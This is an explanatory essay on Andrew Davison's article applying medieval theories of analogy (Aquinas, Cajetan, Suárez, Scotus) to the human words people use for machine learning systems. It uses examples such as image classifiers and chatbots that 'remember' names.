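# Andrew Davison on machine learning and theological analogy

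## The problem of using human words for machines

*Machine Learning and Theological Traditions of Analogy*, an article by the theologian Andrew Davison (*Modern Theology*, volume 37, issue 2, 2021, pages 254–274), examines what words such as "remember" or "solve" mean when people apply them to machines. In machine learning, a computer model's numbers are adjusted on example data until the model gives useful outputs for new cases. Davison writes in his abstract that the resulting systems have properties at least in some way akin to aspects of human cognition, or of animal cognition more widely. He thinks it "ill-advised" either to call those properties simply equivalent to human faculties or to declare the two wholly disjoint. He finds a middle way in analogy, the use of one word in different but related senses. He takes his accounts of analogy from three scholastic writers, who worked in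 the Aristotelian tradition of the medieval universities: Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century, Cardinal Thomas de Vio Cajetan around 1500 and the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez around 1600.

According to the University of Oxford's page *Professor Andrew Davison*, Davison took a doctorate in biochemistry at Oxford before turning to theology, taught theology and natural sciences at Cambridge from 2014 to 2024, and then became Regius Professor of Divinity at Oxford. In his profile at Christ Church, his Oxford college, he calls himself a "Thomist", a follower of Aquinas, but he regards Aquinas as a good place to start rather than as a man with all the answers.

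In *AI meets theology*, a Christ Church, Oxford, interview from the autumn of 2024, Davison said the question came to him at a series of AI conferences early in his time at Cambridge. He noticed that computer scientists and humanities scholars risked talking past one another when they used "remember", "create" or "solve". The humanities scholars liked to point out that a computer does none of these things in the way a person can. Davison agrees, but he adds that nobody is using the words in a completely different sense either, as people do when they speak of the bark of a tree and the bark of a dog.

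Suppose an engineer says that a program has solved a timetabling problem, meaning that its output puts no teacher in two rooms at once. A literary scholar replies that the program has solved nothing, meaning that there was nobody in it to be puzzled. Both may well be right, since they are using "solved" in different senses, but each thinks the other is confused.

The debate over describing AI in human terms continues. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review the habit and note that experts fall into it too. An expert who writes that a model "understands" a question has assumed what is in dispute. Grammar may be part of the problem. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb casts ChatGPT as a speaker, and readers easily supply the intentions that speakers normally have. Freire and colleagues accept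 that present systems can support "as-if" descriptions in terms of goals, memory or inference, but hold that any stronger claim needs its own evidence, one capacity at a time. That is sound advice about evidence, but it doesn't explain what an "as-if" description is. If a system has memory only in an "as-if" sense, we still need an account of how that sense relates to the ordinary one, and Davison thinks the scholastics can help provide it.

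### Three ways of using one word

Medieval logicians sorted words into three classes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy* describes along with their history. A speaker uses a word univocally of two things when it has the same sense for both, as "animal" does for a human being and an ox. A speaker uses a word equivocally when the senses are unrelated. The stock Latin example was *canis*, the name of a barking animal, a sea creature and a constellation, and Davison's English example is "bark". A speaker uses a word analogically when the senses differ but are related, and the favourite example was "healthy". A dog is healthy because it has health, and its food is healthy because it helps to cause health in the dog.

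Suppose a chatbot's software stores your name and feeds it back to the model at the next session, and someone says "the system remembers your name". (This example is not Davison's.) On a univocal reading, "remembers" means the same as it does of a friend. The system learned the name, has kept it in mind and now recalls it as yours, so you might feel flattered, and the system would be at fault if it forgot. On an equivocal reading, the word only sounds like the one we use of friends, so a hearer who knows the human sense should learn nothing from the sentence. But hearers do learn that they gave the system their name earlier and need not type it again, and they work this out from what they know about people who remember. On an analogical reading, something in the machine's case corresponds to something in the friend's, though the meaning of the word has shifted.

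Theologians had needed such a reading for a harder case. Christians say that God is wise and that some people are wise. In the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, in the article *Whether what is said of God and of creatures is univocally predicated*, Aquinas argues that the word "wise" cannot have the same sense in both statements. When we call a man wise, we pick out a quality distinct from what he is, from his power and from the fact that he exists; he could lose it and still be a man. Aquinas holds that God has no parts or separable qualities, so God's wisdom is not distinct from God's existence. The word therefore "in some degree circumscribes and comprehends" what it names when we use it of a man, but when we use it of God it names something that goes beyond its meaning.

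The senses cannot be unrelated either. If they were, Aquinas says, nobody could know or prove anything about God from created things, because every such argument would commit the fallacy of equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning between the premises and the conclusion. He thinks philosophers have proved many things about God, and he cites St Paul (Romans 1:20) for the view that the visible world makes the invisible God known. He concludes that "wise" must belong to a third class, between the other two, which he explains with the example of "healthy".

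The argument against equivocation also applies quite well to machines. Suppose someone reasons that whoever remembers a promise is bound by it, that the system remembers the promise, and that the system is therefore bound by it. If "remembers" changes meaning between the first premise and the second, the argument fails, however natural it sounds. But if no inference about humans could be applied to machines, engineers would have no reason to borrow the word, and users could not rely on it as they evidently do. Calling the word analogical is therefore not enough, because we still have to find out which inferences remain valid when it is applied to machines.

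The argument against univocity carries over less well. It rests on Aquinas's belief that God has no parts and that everything else depends on God, and neither is true of a computer. Davison relates the two cases differently in a second, shorter abstract in Cambridge's online repository. He writes that theologians have had to think about words that stretch across the widest of all differences, the one between creature and creator, and so have a good deal to offer for "the more mundane case of the maker and the made", that is, for human beings and their computers. This argument from the harder case to the easier one is attractive, but it has a gap. Aquinas thinks "wise" applies to God because creatures have their wisdom from God and an effect bears some likeness to its cause, even where it falls short of it, not merely because speakers can stretch the word. Anyone who wants to borrow his conclusion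 for computers has to find a comparable tie between human memory and the machine's storage that makes the same word fit both.

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan of the generation after Aquinas, raised an old objection to having a third class at all. Scotus, who with Aquinas was the subject of Davison's doctorate in theology, came to hold that "being" is univocal, even when we say it of both God and creatures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument, we can be certain that something is a being while doubting what sort of being it is, so we must have a simple concept of being that covers all the sorts. A similar argument applies to memory. A user may be certain that a chatbot retains her name while doubting that it has a mind. She therefore seems to have a thin concept, retention, that applies to her friend and the chatbot in exactly the same sense. One could then argue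 for using "retention" and dropping the richer word "memory".

This looks right for some words, such as "stores", which may well be univocal between one computer and another, and perhaps between a computer and a filing cabinet. But Scotus also offered the test that a word is univocal if affirming and denying it of the same thing produces a contradiction. People say of chatbots, "It remembers your name, though of course it doesn't really remember", without any sense of contradicting themselves, which suggests that "remember" changes meaning within the sentence. Most of the words in the quarrel that Davison describes behave the same way. Words that imply less would avoid the difficulty, but they would no longer say what people wanted to say with "remember" or "create".

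### What the machine does

How much a human word's meaning has to change when applied to a machine depends on what the machine is doing. In *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence lecture*, given for Westminster Abbey in March 2025, Davison told school students that AI is an enormous exercise in finding patterns in data, and that the simplest example is a straight line on a graph.

His graph plots the weights of the children in a school class against their heights. The points lie roughly along a slope, so one can draw a line through them, and a line of this kind has the formula

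weight = *a* × height + *b*

where *a* fixes how steeply the line rises and *b* how high on the page it sits. Those are the only ways in which one such line can differ from another. The two numbers are the model's parameters, the values that fitting adjusts. Once they are in place one can set the data aside and put questions to the line alone. What would a child 148 cm tall probably weigh? About 52 kg, and the line gives that answer whether or not the class has a child of exactly that height.

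With more parameters, a model can capture more than a slope. Davison's next example is a system that labels pictures of fruit. At first its answers are hopeless. Someone adjusts some of the parameters, which Davison likens to dials, and tries again. Whether the result is slightly better or slightly worse shows which way to turn the dials next. After billions of rounds, the dials are set so that the system labels most pictures correctly. In the question session that followed, recorded in Westminster Abbey's *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence Q&A* (2025), he added that in supervised learning the results are judged against answers people supply in advance, say 100,000 pictures with the label "cat" and 100,000 with the label "dog". The system then applies the same patterns to pictures without labels.

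Davison describes ChatGPT as a vastly larger version of the same sort of thing, with the pattern of a great mass of human writing held in "something like 200 billion" numbers, his own estimate for the version he showed the students. He also compares the result to a line through data in 200 billion dimensions. This treats how many adjustable numbers the model has as the same as how many measurements each data point has. The two are equal for a straight line on a flat page but need not be in general, and he immediately offers another picture that keeps them separate.

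This description could be given entirely in terms of numbers and adjustments, without "remember" or any other word for a mental act. Yet in one lecture Davison says that you ask the fruit system to "guess", and that AI tends to be "really clever until it's not". In the same lecture he defines AI as getting computers, which in his view have no intelligence, to do what people need intelligence for. In the question session he said more bluntly that there is no thing there that knows anything. Taken alone, that remark would put him with the humanities scholars at his conferences. It fits the middle way only if he is denying knowledge in the human sense and leaving the related senses open, as he seems to do when he allows that computers may be good at doing "in their own way" what people do by intelligence. Like nearly everyone else, he finds it hard to explain the machine to students without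 the borrowed words.

The lecture came four years after the article, and ChatGPT was released only in November 2022. The line, the fruit and the 200 billion dials therefore show how Davison explains machine learning now, which may not be how he explained it in 2021. He does not promise, in either abstract, a theory of why models generalise, that is, why a pattern drawn from old examples should hold for new ones. His question is about the words we use for machines, and he would need mathematics and engineering to explain generalisation. *The Revd Professor Andrew Davison*, a profile published by Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, when he was a fellow there, describes the work as applying medieval accounts of analogy to what we mean when we attribute human-like capacities to machine learning.

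### The order of the argument

This account of the article is based on Davison's two abstracts, the Christ Church interview and his later talks. The medieval arguments come from Aquinas's text and the history of analogy in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*. Any example or inference that goes beyond these sources is a reconstruction.

In the longer abstract Davison gives the order in which he takes the scholastic accounts. He begins with those that put the weight on "the ingenuity of the speaker", who applies a word beyond its usual domain; several of the kinds of analogy that Cajetan distinguished bear on this. He then moves to accounts on which the analogy rests more objectively on a connection in reality, here between the human being and the computer. That connection may be direct, because human beings make computers, or it may run through a relation that both have to something more ultimate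 still. Towards the end this leads him to ask whether all such faculties have their origin in God. His closing observation concerns theology itself. Theologians who write about science mostly take account of what the sciences have found, but sometimes, as here, they can offer something in return, and what they offer is often philosophical. (The separate question of whether a machine acts at all, or is only an instrument with which people act, he left to a later article, *Tools are for the worker* (2024).)

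Each account in the sequence assumes more about the world than the one before. If "remembers" is only a speaker's clever extension of a word, using it assumes nothing about the machine beyond some resemblance that a listener can recognize. If the word fits because people made the machine, then making something must pass on a likeness from the maker to the thing made. If it fits because human and machine both depend on a common source, then that source must exist. A reader who does not believe in God can follow Davison through the first account and perhaps the second, but not the third. How much this helps such a reader depends on whether the earlier accounts hold without the last one.

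## Analogy as a speaker's extension of a word

Cajetan (1953) says in *The Analogy of Names and The Concept of Being*, the English version of a treatise he wrote in 1498, that almost all analogical words began with a single plain sense. People first used "wisdom" for human wisdom, and it meant the same thing for every wise person. When they came to think about God and noticed a likeness between God and the wise, they extended the word to cover what they had noticed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the late Roman philosopher Boethius had earlier distinguished words that have several senses by accident, like *canis*, from words that have them because a speaker intended it, and he linked the intended kind with metaphor.

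Davison begins with accounts that stress the speaker's ingenuity in extending a word, but he doesn't specify in his abstract which kinds of analogy he means, or pair any scholastic with a particular machine. Metaphor is surely one of these kinds. For anything further, readers have to turn to the scholastics themselves, who thought some extended uses of words were much better grounded than others.

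### Metaphor and proper naming

In the *Summa* (New Advent, *Question 13. The names of God*), Aquinas asks whether we can say anything of God literally, or whether all our words for God are metaphors, as when people call God a stone or a lion. He answers that it depends on what the word's meaning includes. "Stone" means a material thing, so God, who has no body, can be a stone only by metaphor. "Good" and "living" don't imply a body, although we learned them from creatures with bodies and our ways of speaking still show it. Aquinas therefore separates the quality a word names from the way we usually encounter that quality in creatures. God can literally have the quality without having it in that way.

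A metaphor transfers only part of a word's meaning. If you call a brave man a lion, you attribute the lion's courage to him, but not its mane. We say a meadow "smiles" because its flowering is beautiful in the way a smile is, and we can't explain the phrase without referring to faces.

For a computer, the corresponding test is whether the word's meaning includes a condition that the computer cannot meet. "Blush" includes having a face with blood in it, so a computer can blush only metaphorically. "Count" seems to include no such condition. People disagree about "remember" and "recognise", and often their disagreement is more about the word than about the machine. Someone who thinks awareness is part of the meaning of "recognise" will regard every use of it for an unaware machine as a metaphor, whatever engineers report about the machine. Aquinas was worried that God exceeds our words, whereas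 a computer, if anything, falls short of them. His test probably still applies, since it depends only on what the word's meaning includes.

### Cajetan's three kinds of analogy

In his treatise, Cajetan sorts everything that people had called analogy into three kinds, and he thinks that only the last, proportionality, really deserves the name. He answers Scotus by name, having held the chair of Thomist metaphysics at Padua and disputed there with the holder of the rival Scotist chair.

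In the analogy of inequality, a word has exactly the same sense in two cases, but one thing has the quality more perfectly than the other. Cajetan's example is "body", applied to the heavens and to things on earth. In medieval physics, the heavenly bodies ranked higher, but the definition of a body, a substance with three dimensions, is the same for both. Cajetan calls this kind "entirely foreign to analogy" and says that the rules for univocal words apply to it. People who say that one program sorts pictures better than another are making this kind of comparison, without extending the meaning of any word.

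"Healthy" illustrates the analogy of attribution. Medicine, like the dog's food, is called healthy because it causes health in the animal, and urine is called healthy because a doctor can read the animal's health from it, though neither has any health of its own. This is extrinsic attribution, in which only the first thing, here the animal, has the quality named. (Suárez gave more weight to the intrinsic kind, in which the other things have it too.) It follows, Cajetan says, that one cannot define healthy medicine or healthy urine without mentioning the health of the animal, and that no single meaning of "healthy" covers all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of a faulty argument that ignores this, from the thirteenth-century logician Peter of Spain, which concludes that a sample of urine is an animal because it is healthy and all healthy things are animals.

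The analogy of proportionality comes from Greek mathematics. A proportion is the relation of one quantity to another, and a proportionality is a likeness between two such relations. Eight is to four as six is to three, because in each pair the first number is twice the second. Philosophers then extended the idea to relations that have nothing to do with numbers. The general form is

A : B :: C : D

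and Cajetan illustrates it with the verb "to see". Sight presents something to the living body as understanding presents something to the mind, so we say that a person sees a tree and also that she sees the point:

sight : body :: understanding : mind

Body and mind need not resemble each other for this to hold. The likeness lies between the relations.

Cajetan classes metaphor as improper proportionality. "Smile" has one full meaning, which applies to a face, and we extend the word to a meadow figuratively. In proper proportionality, each thing really has what the word names. His example is "principle", in the old sense of what something begins from or rests on. The heart is a principle of the animal as the foundation is a principle of the house, and both statements are literal.

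Proper proportionality therefore fits somewhat awkwardly with accounts that stress the speaker's ingenuity. Noticing that two relations are alike may take wit, but the likeness must exist before anyone can notice it. Cajetan prefers this kind of analogy because it picks out something in each of the things named. The nominalists, medieval philosophers who denied that things share common natures, would not have accepted this, since they held that so-called analogical terms were either metaphors or plain equivocations.

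Scholars dispute whether Cajetan's scheme is also Aquinas's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. Aquinas relied on proportionality in the earlier *De veritate*, but attribution is prominent in the *Summa*. Bernard Montagnes and John Wippel conclude that Cajetan departs from Aquinas's mature view. Joshua Hochschild replies that Aquinas never changed his mind and chose whichever kind of analogy suited the context. A reader can use the scheme to think about computers without settling whose it is, though it would be rash to present Cajetan's words as Aquinas's.

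### "The classifier recognises a cat"

Consider a program that has been through the kind of training Davison describes, on pictures that people labelled "cat" or "dog". It receives a new picture, in the form of numbers for the colour of each point, and puts out the word "cat". An onlooker says, "The classifier recognises a cat." What has she committed herself to? (The example is not Davison's, and the three readings of it are a reconstruction from Cajetan's categories.)

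A speaker who says metaphorically that a classifier "recognises" a cat claims very little. The word keeps its one full sense, and only part of that sense applies to the classifier, just as only part of what "smile" means applies to a smiling meadow. She asserts only that the output resembles what a person would say on recognising a cat, and she can add "of course, it doesn't really recognise anything" without retracting anything. Evidence can still count against her. If the program answered "cat" to every picture, the resemblance would be gone and the metaphor would be a poor one. She would also be wrong if the classifier turned out to have everything that "recognise" means, because a metaphor would then understate the case. Whether that could happen depends on what the word includes, which is Aquinas's question again.

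Under extrinsic attribution, only people do the recognising. Someone recognised the cats in the training pictures and typed the labels, and someone else later reads the output and learns that a picture contains a cat. We call the classifier a recogniser much as we call medicine and urine healthy, because it helps to bring about human recognition or carries the traces of it. The onlooker claims that the program has a real relation to people who recognise cats, but claims nothing about the program taken alone. She is mistaken if that relation is missing, for instance if the labels came from a random number generator and nobody ever used the results. A program that grouped the cats together without any labels would be a harder case, because it would not be related to people through labels but might still be related to them through its use.

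This reading is modest, but it has a weakness that Aquinas found in a similar position about God. Some people held that "God is good" means only that God causes goodness. Aquinas replies, in the New Advent text, that God also causes bodies, so by the same reasoning we would have to say that God is a body. If a causal relation were enough, too many words would apply. The file that holds the labels is more closely connected to human recognition than the classifier is, yet nobody says that the file recognises cats. The difference must lie in something that only the classifier does, which extrinsic attribution leaves out.

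Read as proper proportionality, the onlooker's sentence has the form

a person's judgement "cat" : what she sees :: the output "cat" : the numbers the classifier receives

and it asserts that the output depends on the numbers in something like the way that the judgement depends on the sight. A person who can recognise cats has met cats before. Because of that she can pick out one she has never met, from an odd angle or half behind a chair, and she doesn't take the chair for a cat. The onlooker now commits herself to the classifier's doing something that corresponds to this with its numbers, and to its really doing it, since in proper proportionality each side has what the word names. It does not count against her that the classifier has no eyes. Nor does she need any causal tie between human and machine: Hochschild points out that the eye and the intellect both see, in their different ways,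 though neither act of seeing causes the other.

A difference between the two relations would count against her. If every cat in the training pictures was lying on a sofa, the classifier might answer "cat" to an empty sofa and miss a cat in a field, even if it had matched the training labels almost perfectly. The sentence might still pass as a metaphor or as extrinsic attribution, but it would be false as proper proportionality, because the classifier's answers would depend on the presence of a sofa.

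A critic may object that what a person sees affects her judgement through her awareness of it, and that nothing in the classifier corresponds to awareness. The onlooker then has to say which relation she meant. She can admit the difference in awareness and keep her claim if she meant that the classifier's answers follow the presence of cats from one new picture to the next. If she meant that the classifier consciously notices cats, she needs a different kind of evidence, because labelling pictures correctly, however many there are, doesn't show conscious noticing.

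### Whether proportionality is informative

One complaint about proportionality is that it amounts only to the claim that each thing acts in its own way. God is wise in the way that suits God, and the classifier recognises in the way that suits classifiers. The same reasoning would allow us to say that a stone swims in the way that suits stones.

The complaint has some force in theology. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument that Aquinas found the same flaw in his own earlier solution. He had compared God's relation to God's properties with our relation to ours, but the difficulty had arisen because those two relations are so unlike. In arithmetic, if eight is to four as some number is to three, that number must be six, because three known terms fix the fourth. But in God's case we lack two terms, since we know neither what divine wisdom is in itself nor what it is for God to have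 it.

The classifier is a much easier case. Engineers can record exactly what goes in and what comes out, and they can do this almost as precisely for a person looking at a screen. They could show both the same thousand pictures, changing one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the background or how much of the cat is hidden. They could then compare which pictures each gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose both are right 95 per cent of the time, but the person gets foxes at dusk wrong and the classifier gets empty sofas wrong. Their scores would be equal, but their outputs would be related to their inputs in quite different ways. If both got mostly the same pictures wrong, and grew worse under the same changes, the analogy would be better founded. We would learn something from either result, so the complaint fails here.

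Cajetan borrows an example from Aristotle. A squid has a pounce (a stiff internal shell), a fish has a spine, and other animals have bone. Aristotle could not find a single name for all three, but he observed that certain properties follow from them as if they had one nature. An anatomist can reason about those properties without supposing that a pounce is bone. Similarly, one can list the things that go with a person's ability to recognise cats, such as coping with odd angles or being fooled by a realistic toy, and check how much of the list holds for the classifier.

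The comparison yields degrees of likeness, but Cajetan's distinction between proper and metaphorical use has no degrees. Two ratios of numbers are either equal or unequal, but philosophers lost this exact test when they widened "proportion" to include any relation of conformity or capacity. Cajetan's definition sets no threshold for how alike two sets of errors must be for the use of "recognises" to be proper.

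### The univocity objection

Followers of Scotus object instead that analogy works only by relying on a shared core of univocal meaning. Lyonhart (2024) defends this view in *Scotus, Aquinas, & Radical Orthodoxy*. "The Titanic sank" and "the Titanic has not sunk" contradict each other only if both speakers mean the same ship. If one of them means a large rugby player in the bath, both statements can be true. Valid arguments also need their terms to keep the same meaning throughout. Scotus adds, in a passage that Lyonhart quotes, that if God's wisdom falls under a wholly different concept, merely related to our concept of human wisdom, we have no better reason to call God wise than to call God a stone, since created stones are also related to God's idea of a stone. Similarly, if "recognises" means something quite different when applied to the classifier, with only some relation to human recognition,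 we have no better reason to say that the classifier recognises cats than to say that it likes them.

Cajetan answers the objection about the stone by saying that one can remove every imperfection from the notion of wisdom and still have wisdom, whereas the notion of a stone includes imperfection however much one refines it. He also thinks that a proportional likeness keeps a word's meaning steady enough for contradictions and arguments, provided one carries the proportion through to the conclusion. Suppose we argue that whatever recognises cats can mistake a good likeness for a cat, and that the classifier recognises cats, so it can mistake a good likeness for a cat. On a univocal reading, we should expect the toys that fool us to fool the classifier, but on Cajetan's we should expect it to be fooled by whatever is a good likeness in terms of its numbers, which might be a pattern that looks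 like nothing to us. We learn less from his conclusion, but it is safer to act on.

Lyonhart is not satisfied with proportionality, because a term needs some meaning of its own before it can stand in a proportion. This is hard to deny, since anyone who says that two relations are alike ought to be able to say in what respect. To find the common core, Scotus takes the notion as it occurs in creatures, strips off the imperfections that accompany it there, and keeps the rest. If we treat "recognises" similarly, removing the eyes, the brain and the feeling of familiarity, we are left with something like "sorts inputs correctly". When a person and a classifier put the same pictures into the same two piles, this is true of both in exactly the same sense. It also passes Scotus's test, because affirming and denying it of the same program, over the same pictures, is a contradiction.

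Correct sorting does seem to be a univocal core of "recognises", but it is too thin to be the word's meaning. A sieve sorts gravel correctly, and few people would say that it recognises the pebbles. Requiring the sorting to draw on earlier examples and extend to new ones excludes the sieve, and this fuller description may well remain univocal, but it still leaves a good deal out. A person who recognises a cat knows that it is alive and may scratch. She may also recognise it as next door's missing tabby, which is different from grouping it with other cats. A system that could also answer questions about cats would share more of this, but one would then have to compare its answers with hers.

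Even "correctly" means something different for the classifier than for the person. In training, the classifier's answer counted as correct if it agreed with the label, whereas the person's answer is correct if it agrees with the animal. If she finds "dog" written under a picture of a cat, she can say that the label is wrong. In training, the same label would have pushed the classifier's numbers towards the mistake.

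## Analogy based on a real connection between human and machine

Cajetan's proportionality requires no causal tie between the things that share a word. It could apply to a person and a classifier that sort pictures in similar ways, even if they had originated on different planets. The accounts Davison considers next do require a connection, either through people as makers or through something more ultimate. His abstract lists Suárez among its sources but doesn't assign him to either connection, so applying Suárez's arguments to computers is a reconstruction, as is applying Aquinas's.

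### Suárez on intrinsic attribution

In *De prima divisione entis in infinitum simpliciter et finitum*, the twenty-eighth of his *Disputationes metaphysicae*, Suárez asks how the word "being" applies to an infinite God and to finite creatures. Aquinas in *De veritate*, and Cajetan after him, had answered with proportionality, saying that God is to God's existence as a creature is to its own. Suárez objects that a likeness between relations is not enough to make a word analogical. A man is to his senses as a horse is to its senses, but "animal" applies to both univocally, and nobody needs the comparison to use it. In a true analogy of proportionality, he thinks, one thing has the name outright and the other has it only through the comparison, as a green meadow "smiles" only by comparison with a man. But a creature is a being through its own existence, simply because it is something and not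 nothing.

Suárez concludes that every true analogy of proportionality contains some metaphor. Cajetan had denied this, and his example still looks sound, because a heart and a foundation are both literally "principles" and neither borrows the name from the other. Suárez's objection seems to apply to the meadow example but not to the heart. It still raises a fair question, since if the heart is a principle because of what it does for the animal, it is hard to see what the comparison with a house contributes.

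Suárez prefers intrinsic attribution. The scholastics called a thing such as Socrates a substance and a feature of him, such as his being bearded, an accident. The accident really exists, but only by belonging to Socrates, and to call it a being is intrinsic attribution. Suárez lists four features of intrinsic attribution that the extrinsic kind, such as calling medicine "healthy", lacks. The word applies properly to the second thing, as "being" does to an accident, and not just figuratively. We can define the second thing without mentioning the first, as we can define human wisdom without mentioning God's. The mind can form one concept of being that covers everything that exists, and "being" can therefore serve in a proof that leads from creatures to God.

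This gives Scotus much of what he had asked for. Salas (2019), in *Francisco Suárez, Analogy of Being*, quotes Suárez's remark that if he had to deny either analogy or the unity of the concept, he would deny analogy, because it is less certain. Many interpreters have read this as an admission that being is univocal. But Suárez holds that a word is univocal only if it expresses a single concept that applies to all its instances on equal terms. "Being", he says, applies first to God, and to everything else only in dependence on God. Correct sorting is the thin core of "recognises" that a person and a classifier share, but if Suárez is right, this does not settle whether the word is univocal. We would also have to ask whether one of them sorts only in dependence on the other.

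For "remembers" to apply by intrinsic attribution to a chatbot that keeps a user's name, the chatbot must have some retention of its own, and that retention must depend on human beings. It meets the first condition, at least in a thin sense, because the name stays in the machine whether or not anyone is using it. The second is harder to meet. Suárez holds that a creature depends on God for its very existence, more than an accident depends on its substance. A computer does depend on people for its design and electricity, but much more loosely, since it could outlast every one of its designers.

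Intrinsic attribution does not remove the need for proportionality either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hochschild argues that whenever attribution links a cause with its effect, it presupposes a proportionality that gives the likeness its form. If he is right, anyone who says that the chatbot remembers because people built it to remember still has to explain how its retention of information resembles theirs.

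### Many to one, and one to another

Aquinas distinguishes two patterns of attribution in the chapters of his *Summa contra Gentiles* that begin with Aquinas.cc's *That nothing is predicated univocally of God and other things*. In "many to one", several things share a word because each is related to some further thing, as food, medicine and urine are all related to the health of an animal. In "one to another", two things share a word because one is related to the other, as an accident is to its substance, without reference to a third. The *Summa Theologiae*, in New Advent's *The names of God*, illustrates both patterns with the word "healthy", which medicine and urine share through the animal, while medicine and the animal share it directly.

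Aquinas accepts only the "one to another" pattern for God and creatures, because "many to one" would require something prior to God. Suárez agrees that we cannot even conceive of such a thing. But this objection does not apply to human beings and computers, since something can be prior to both, and believers hold that God is. The two patterns therefore match Davison's two connections rather well. The pattern is "one to another" if a computer's memory takes its name from human memory, and "many to one" if both take the name from a more ultimate source.

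Could that source be something other than God? A person and a dog may both have memory because they inherited it from common ancestors, but computers don't share those ancestors. Arithmetic looks more promising, because a child and a pocket calculator can both add seven and five, and the same rules apply to both, though neither made them. But those rules determine whether the answers are correct, without giving the child or the calculator the ability to add. Arithmetic also doesn't add anything itself, whereas we call medicine and urine healthy because of their relation to an animal that is itself healthy.

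Aquinas also distinguishes the order in which we name things from the order in which they depend on one another. The healing power in a medicine comes before the health it produces, but we know and name the power from its effect. Similarly, wisdom is in God first, though we first applied the word to people. The two orders coincide for humans and computers, because people had memory, and a word for it, before anyone built a computer.

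### The maker argument

Davison's abstract says only that the direct connection arises "from the human as maker". Aquinas's general account of causes suggests how the argument would run:

1. Every agent produces something like itself.
2. Human beings made the computer.
3. The computer is therefore in some way like human beings.

For Aquinas, an effect can resemble its cause completely, as when human parents have a human child, or only slightly. In the physics of his time, the sun heated things below it without being hot in the same sense, and he thinks creatures fall short of God in a comparable way.

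The argument implies that a chair should resemble the carpenter who made it, but a chair cannot plan, walk or get tired. It resembles the carpenter's idea of a chair instead. Aquinas makes a similar point about houses: the form of a house exists both in the builder's art and in the materials, but in such different ways that even the word "house" is not univocal between the two. By the same reasoning, a computer resembles its engineers' plan for it, and it resembles human memory only if they planned to copy human memory. The designer of a storage chip may have intended only to keep an electrical state stable.

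Machine learning weakens the connection further. A carpenter knows the shape of a furniture leg before cutting it. The people who train Davison's fruit-labelling system decide what counts as a right answer and how to adjust the system's settings, but nobody has the final values in mind beforehand. The trainers start with an idea of the result they want but little idea of how the system will reach it.

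Suárez helps to narrow the first premise. He accepted the old belief that the sun generates gold, but pointed out that it does so from matter that is already a body. Strictly, then, gold depends on the sun only for what the matter did not already have, which excludes being a body. In the same way, a carpenter shapes wood that is already hard, and engineers arrange silicon that already has its electrical properties. If a computer is like its makers because they made it, the likeness must lie in what they contributed.

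People have contributed a great deal to language models. In his 2025 lecture, Davison remarked that "people tend to pass on what they are into what they make". He was thinking of whether our products bear the trace of our sinful impulses, but the remark also helps to answer the objection about the chair. Unlike a chair, ChatGPT gets its patterns from human writing, so it can resemble human speakers in ways that its engineers never planned.

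This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because most of the writers are not the engineers. Dvořák (2021), in *Metaphysical Principles at the Basis of Analogical Predication of God and Creatures*, compares the qualities of creatures to painted portraits of a real person. A portrait resembles the sitter, although the painter made it. A language model's likeness to people comes from a vast number of writers, most of whom never agreed to this use of their work. Davison told the students that a publisher kept emailing him for the right to train models on his books. The model therefore resembles people because it draws on their work, and the premise that agents produce their like does not apply to that kind of resemblance.

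Dvořák cautions that a portrait shares only outward features with its sitter. Writing is likewise an outward product of thought, and a printed anthology contains plenty of it without thinking. Unlike an anthology, a model can answer questions that appear nowhere in its training text, which is a reason to look in it for something that corresponds to a writer's grasp of a subject. That reason comes from the model's performance, not from its origin in human writing. That origin might explain a likeness, but we still need tests like those for the classifier to find out how far the likeness goes.

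Makers can also pass on a limitation instead of a faculty. Davison mentions systems that handled the faces and voices of some groups less accurately than others, and he connects this with the narrow range of people who work on such systems. A program that learns a board game only by playing against itself contains no human writing, so the reply that appeals to training data does not apply to it.

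### Participation and the source of the faculties

Davison asks whether all such faculties originate in God. For human wisdom and goodness, Aquinas's answer is participation, meaning that people receive a share of these qualities from a source that has them fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists three features of participation: the creature is distinct from the quality it has, it resembles the source only imperfectly, and it has the quality because the source causes it. Dvořák explains that "God is wise" is therefore equivalent to "God is wisdom", whereas nobody would infer from "Mary is wise" that Mary is wisdom. Mary's wisdom is an imperfect likeness of God's, which is the original, and the two are not examples of some wisdom in general.

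Davison's lecture suggests two ways a computer could fit into this scheme, though he doesn't explain this in either abstract. The first is through its engineers. Being in God's image includes being a maker, so people who build AI are exercising something they have from God. The second is through its data. Theologians tend to think that the world and human culture are deeply meaningful, he says, and AI can "latch on to that". If the order that a system finds comes from God, then the system is related to God through the world it models as well as through its builders, which looks more like many to one.

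A common source proves little by itself, however. Aquinas writes in *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, that even a stone imitates God in being and in goodness. The stone still knows nothing, and a computer could likewise come ultimately from a God who knows without knowing anything itself. We would first have to find out which qualities the computer has, and participation could then explain where they come from.

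The choice of word also matters. Aquinas says that God knows and is wise. But "remember" seems to imply having a past, and "solve" seems to imply having once lacked the answer, and neither suits a God who is eternal and lacks nothing. A theologian could still trace both to God's knowledge, as limited forms of it, but would then have to explain what they have in common with it.

A reader who does not believe in God can still accept much of this. Suárez's distinction between having a quality and merely being related to something that has it does not depend on God, and neither do the two patterns of attribution. It is also a historical fact that people supplied the design and the training text. But the premise that agents produce things like themselves holds only as a rule with exceptions. Aquinas can be sure that creatures resemble God because he holds that God already has every perfection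 found in them. Engineers, however, lack some of the abilities they give their machines, such as flight.

A reader who does not believe in God can measure a machine only against people and other animals. For Aquinas, human wisdom is itself partial and derived from God's. He also holds that no single creature can represent God's goodness perfectly, so many different creatures represent it better than one could. A believer could therefore regard a machine capacity quite unlike ours as a further partial likeness of God, provided the machine really had that capacity.

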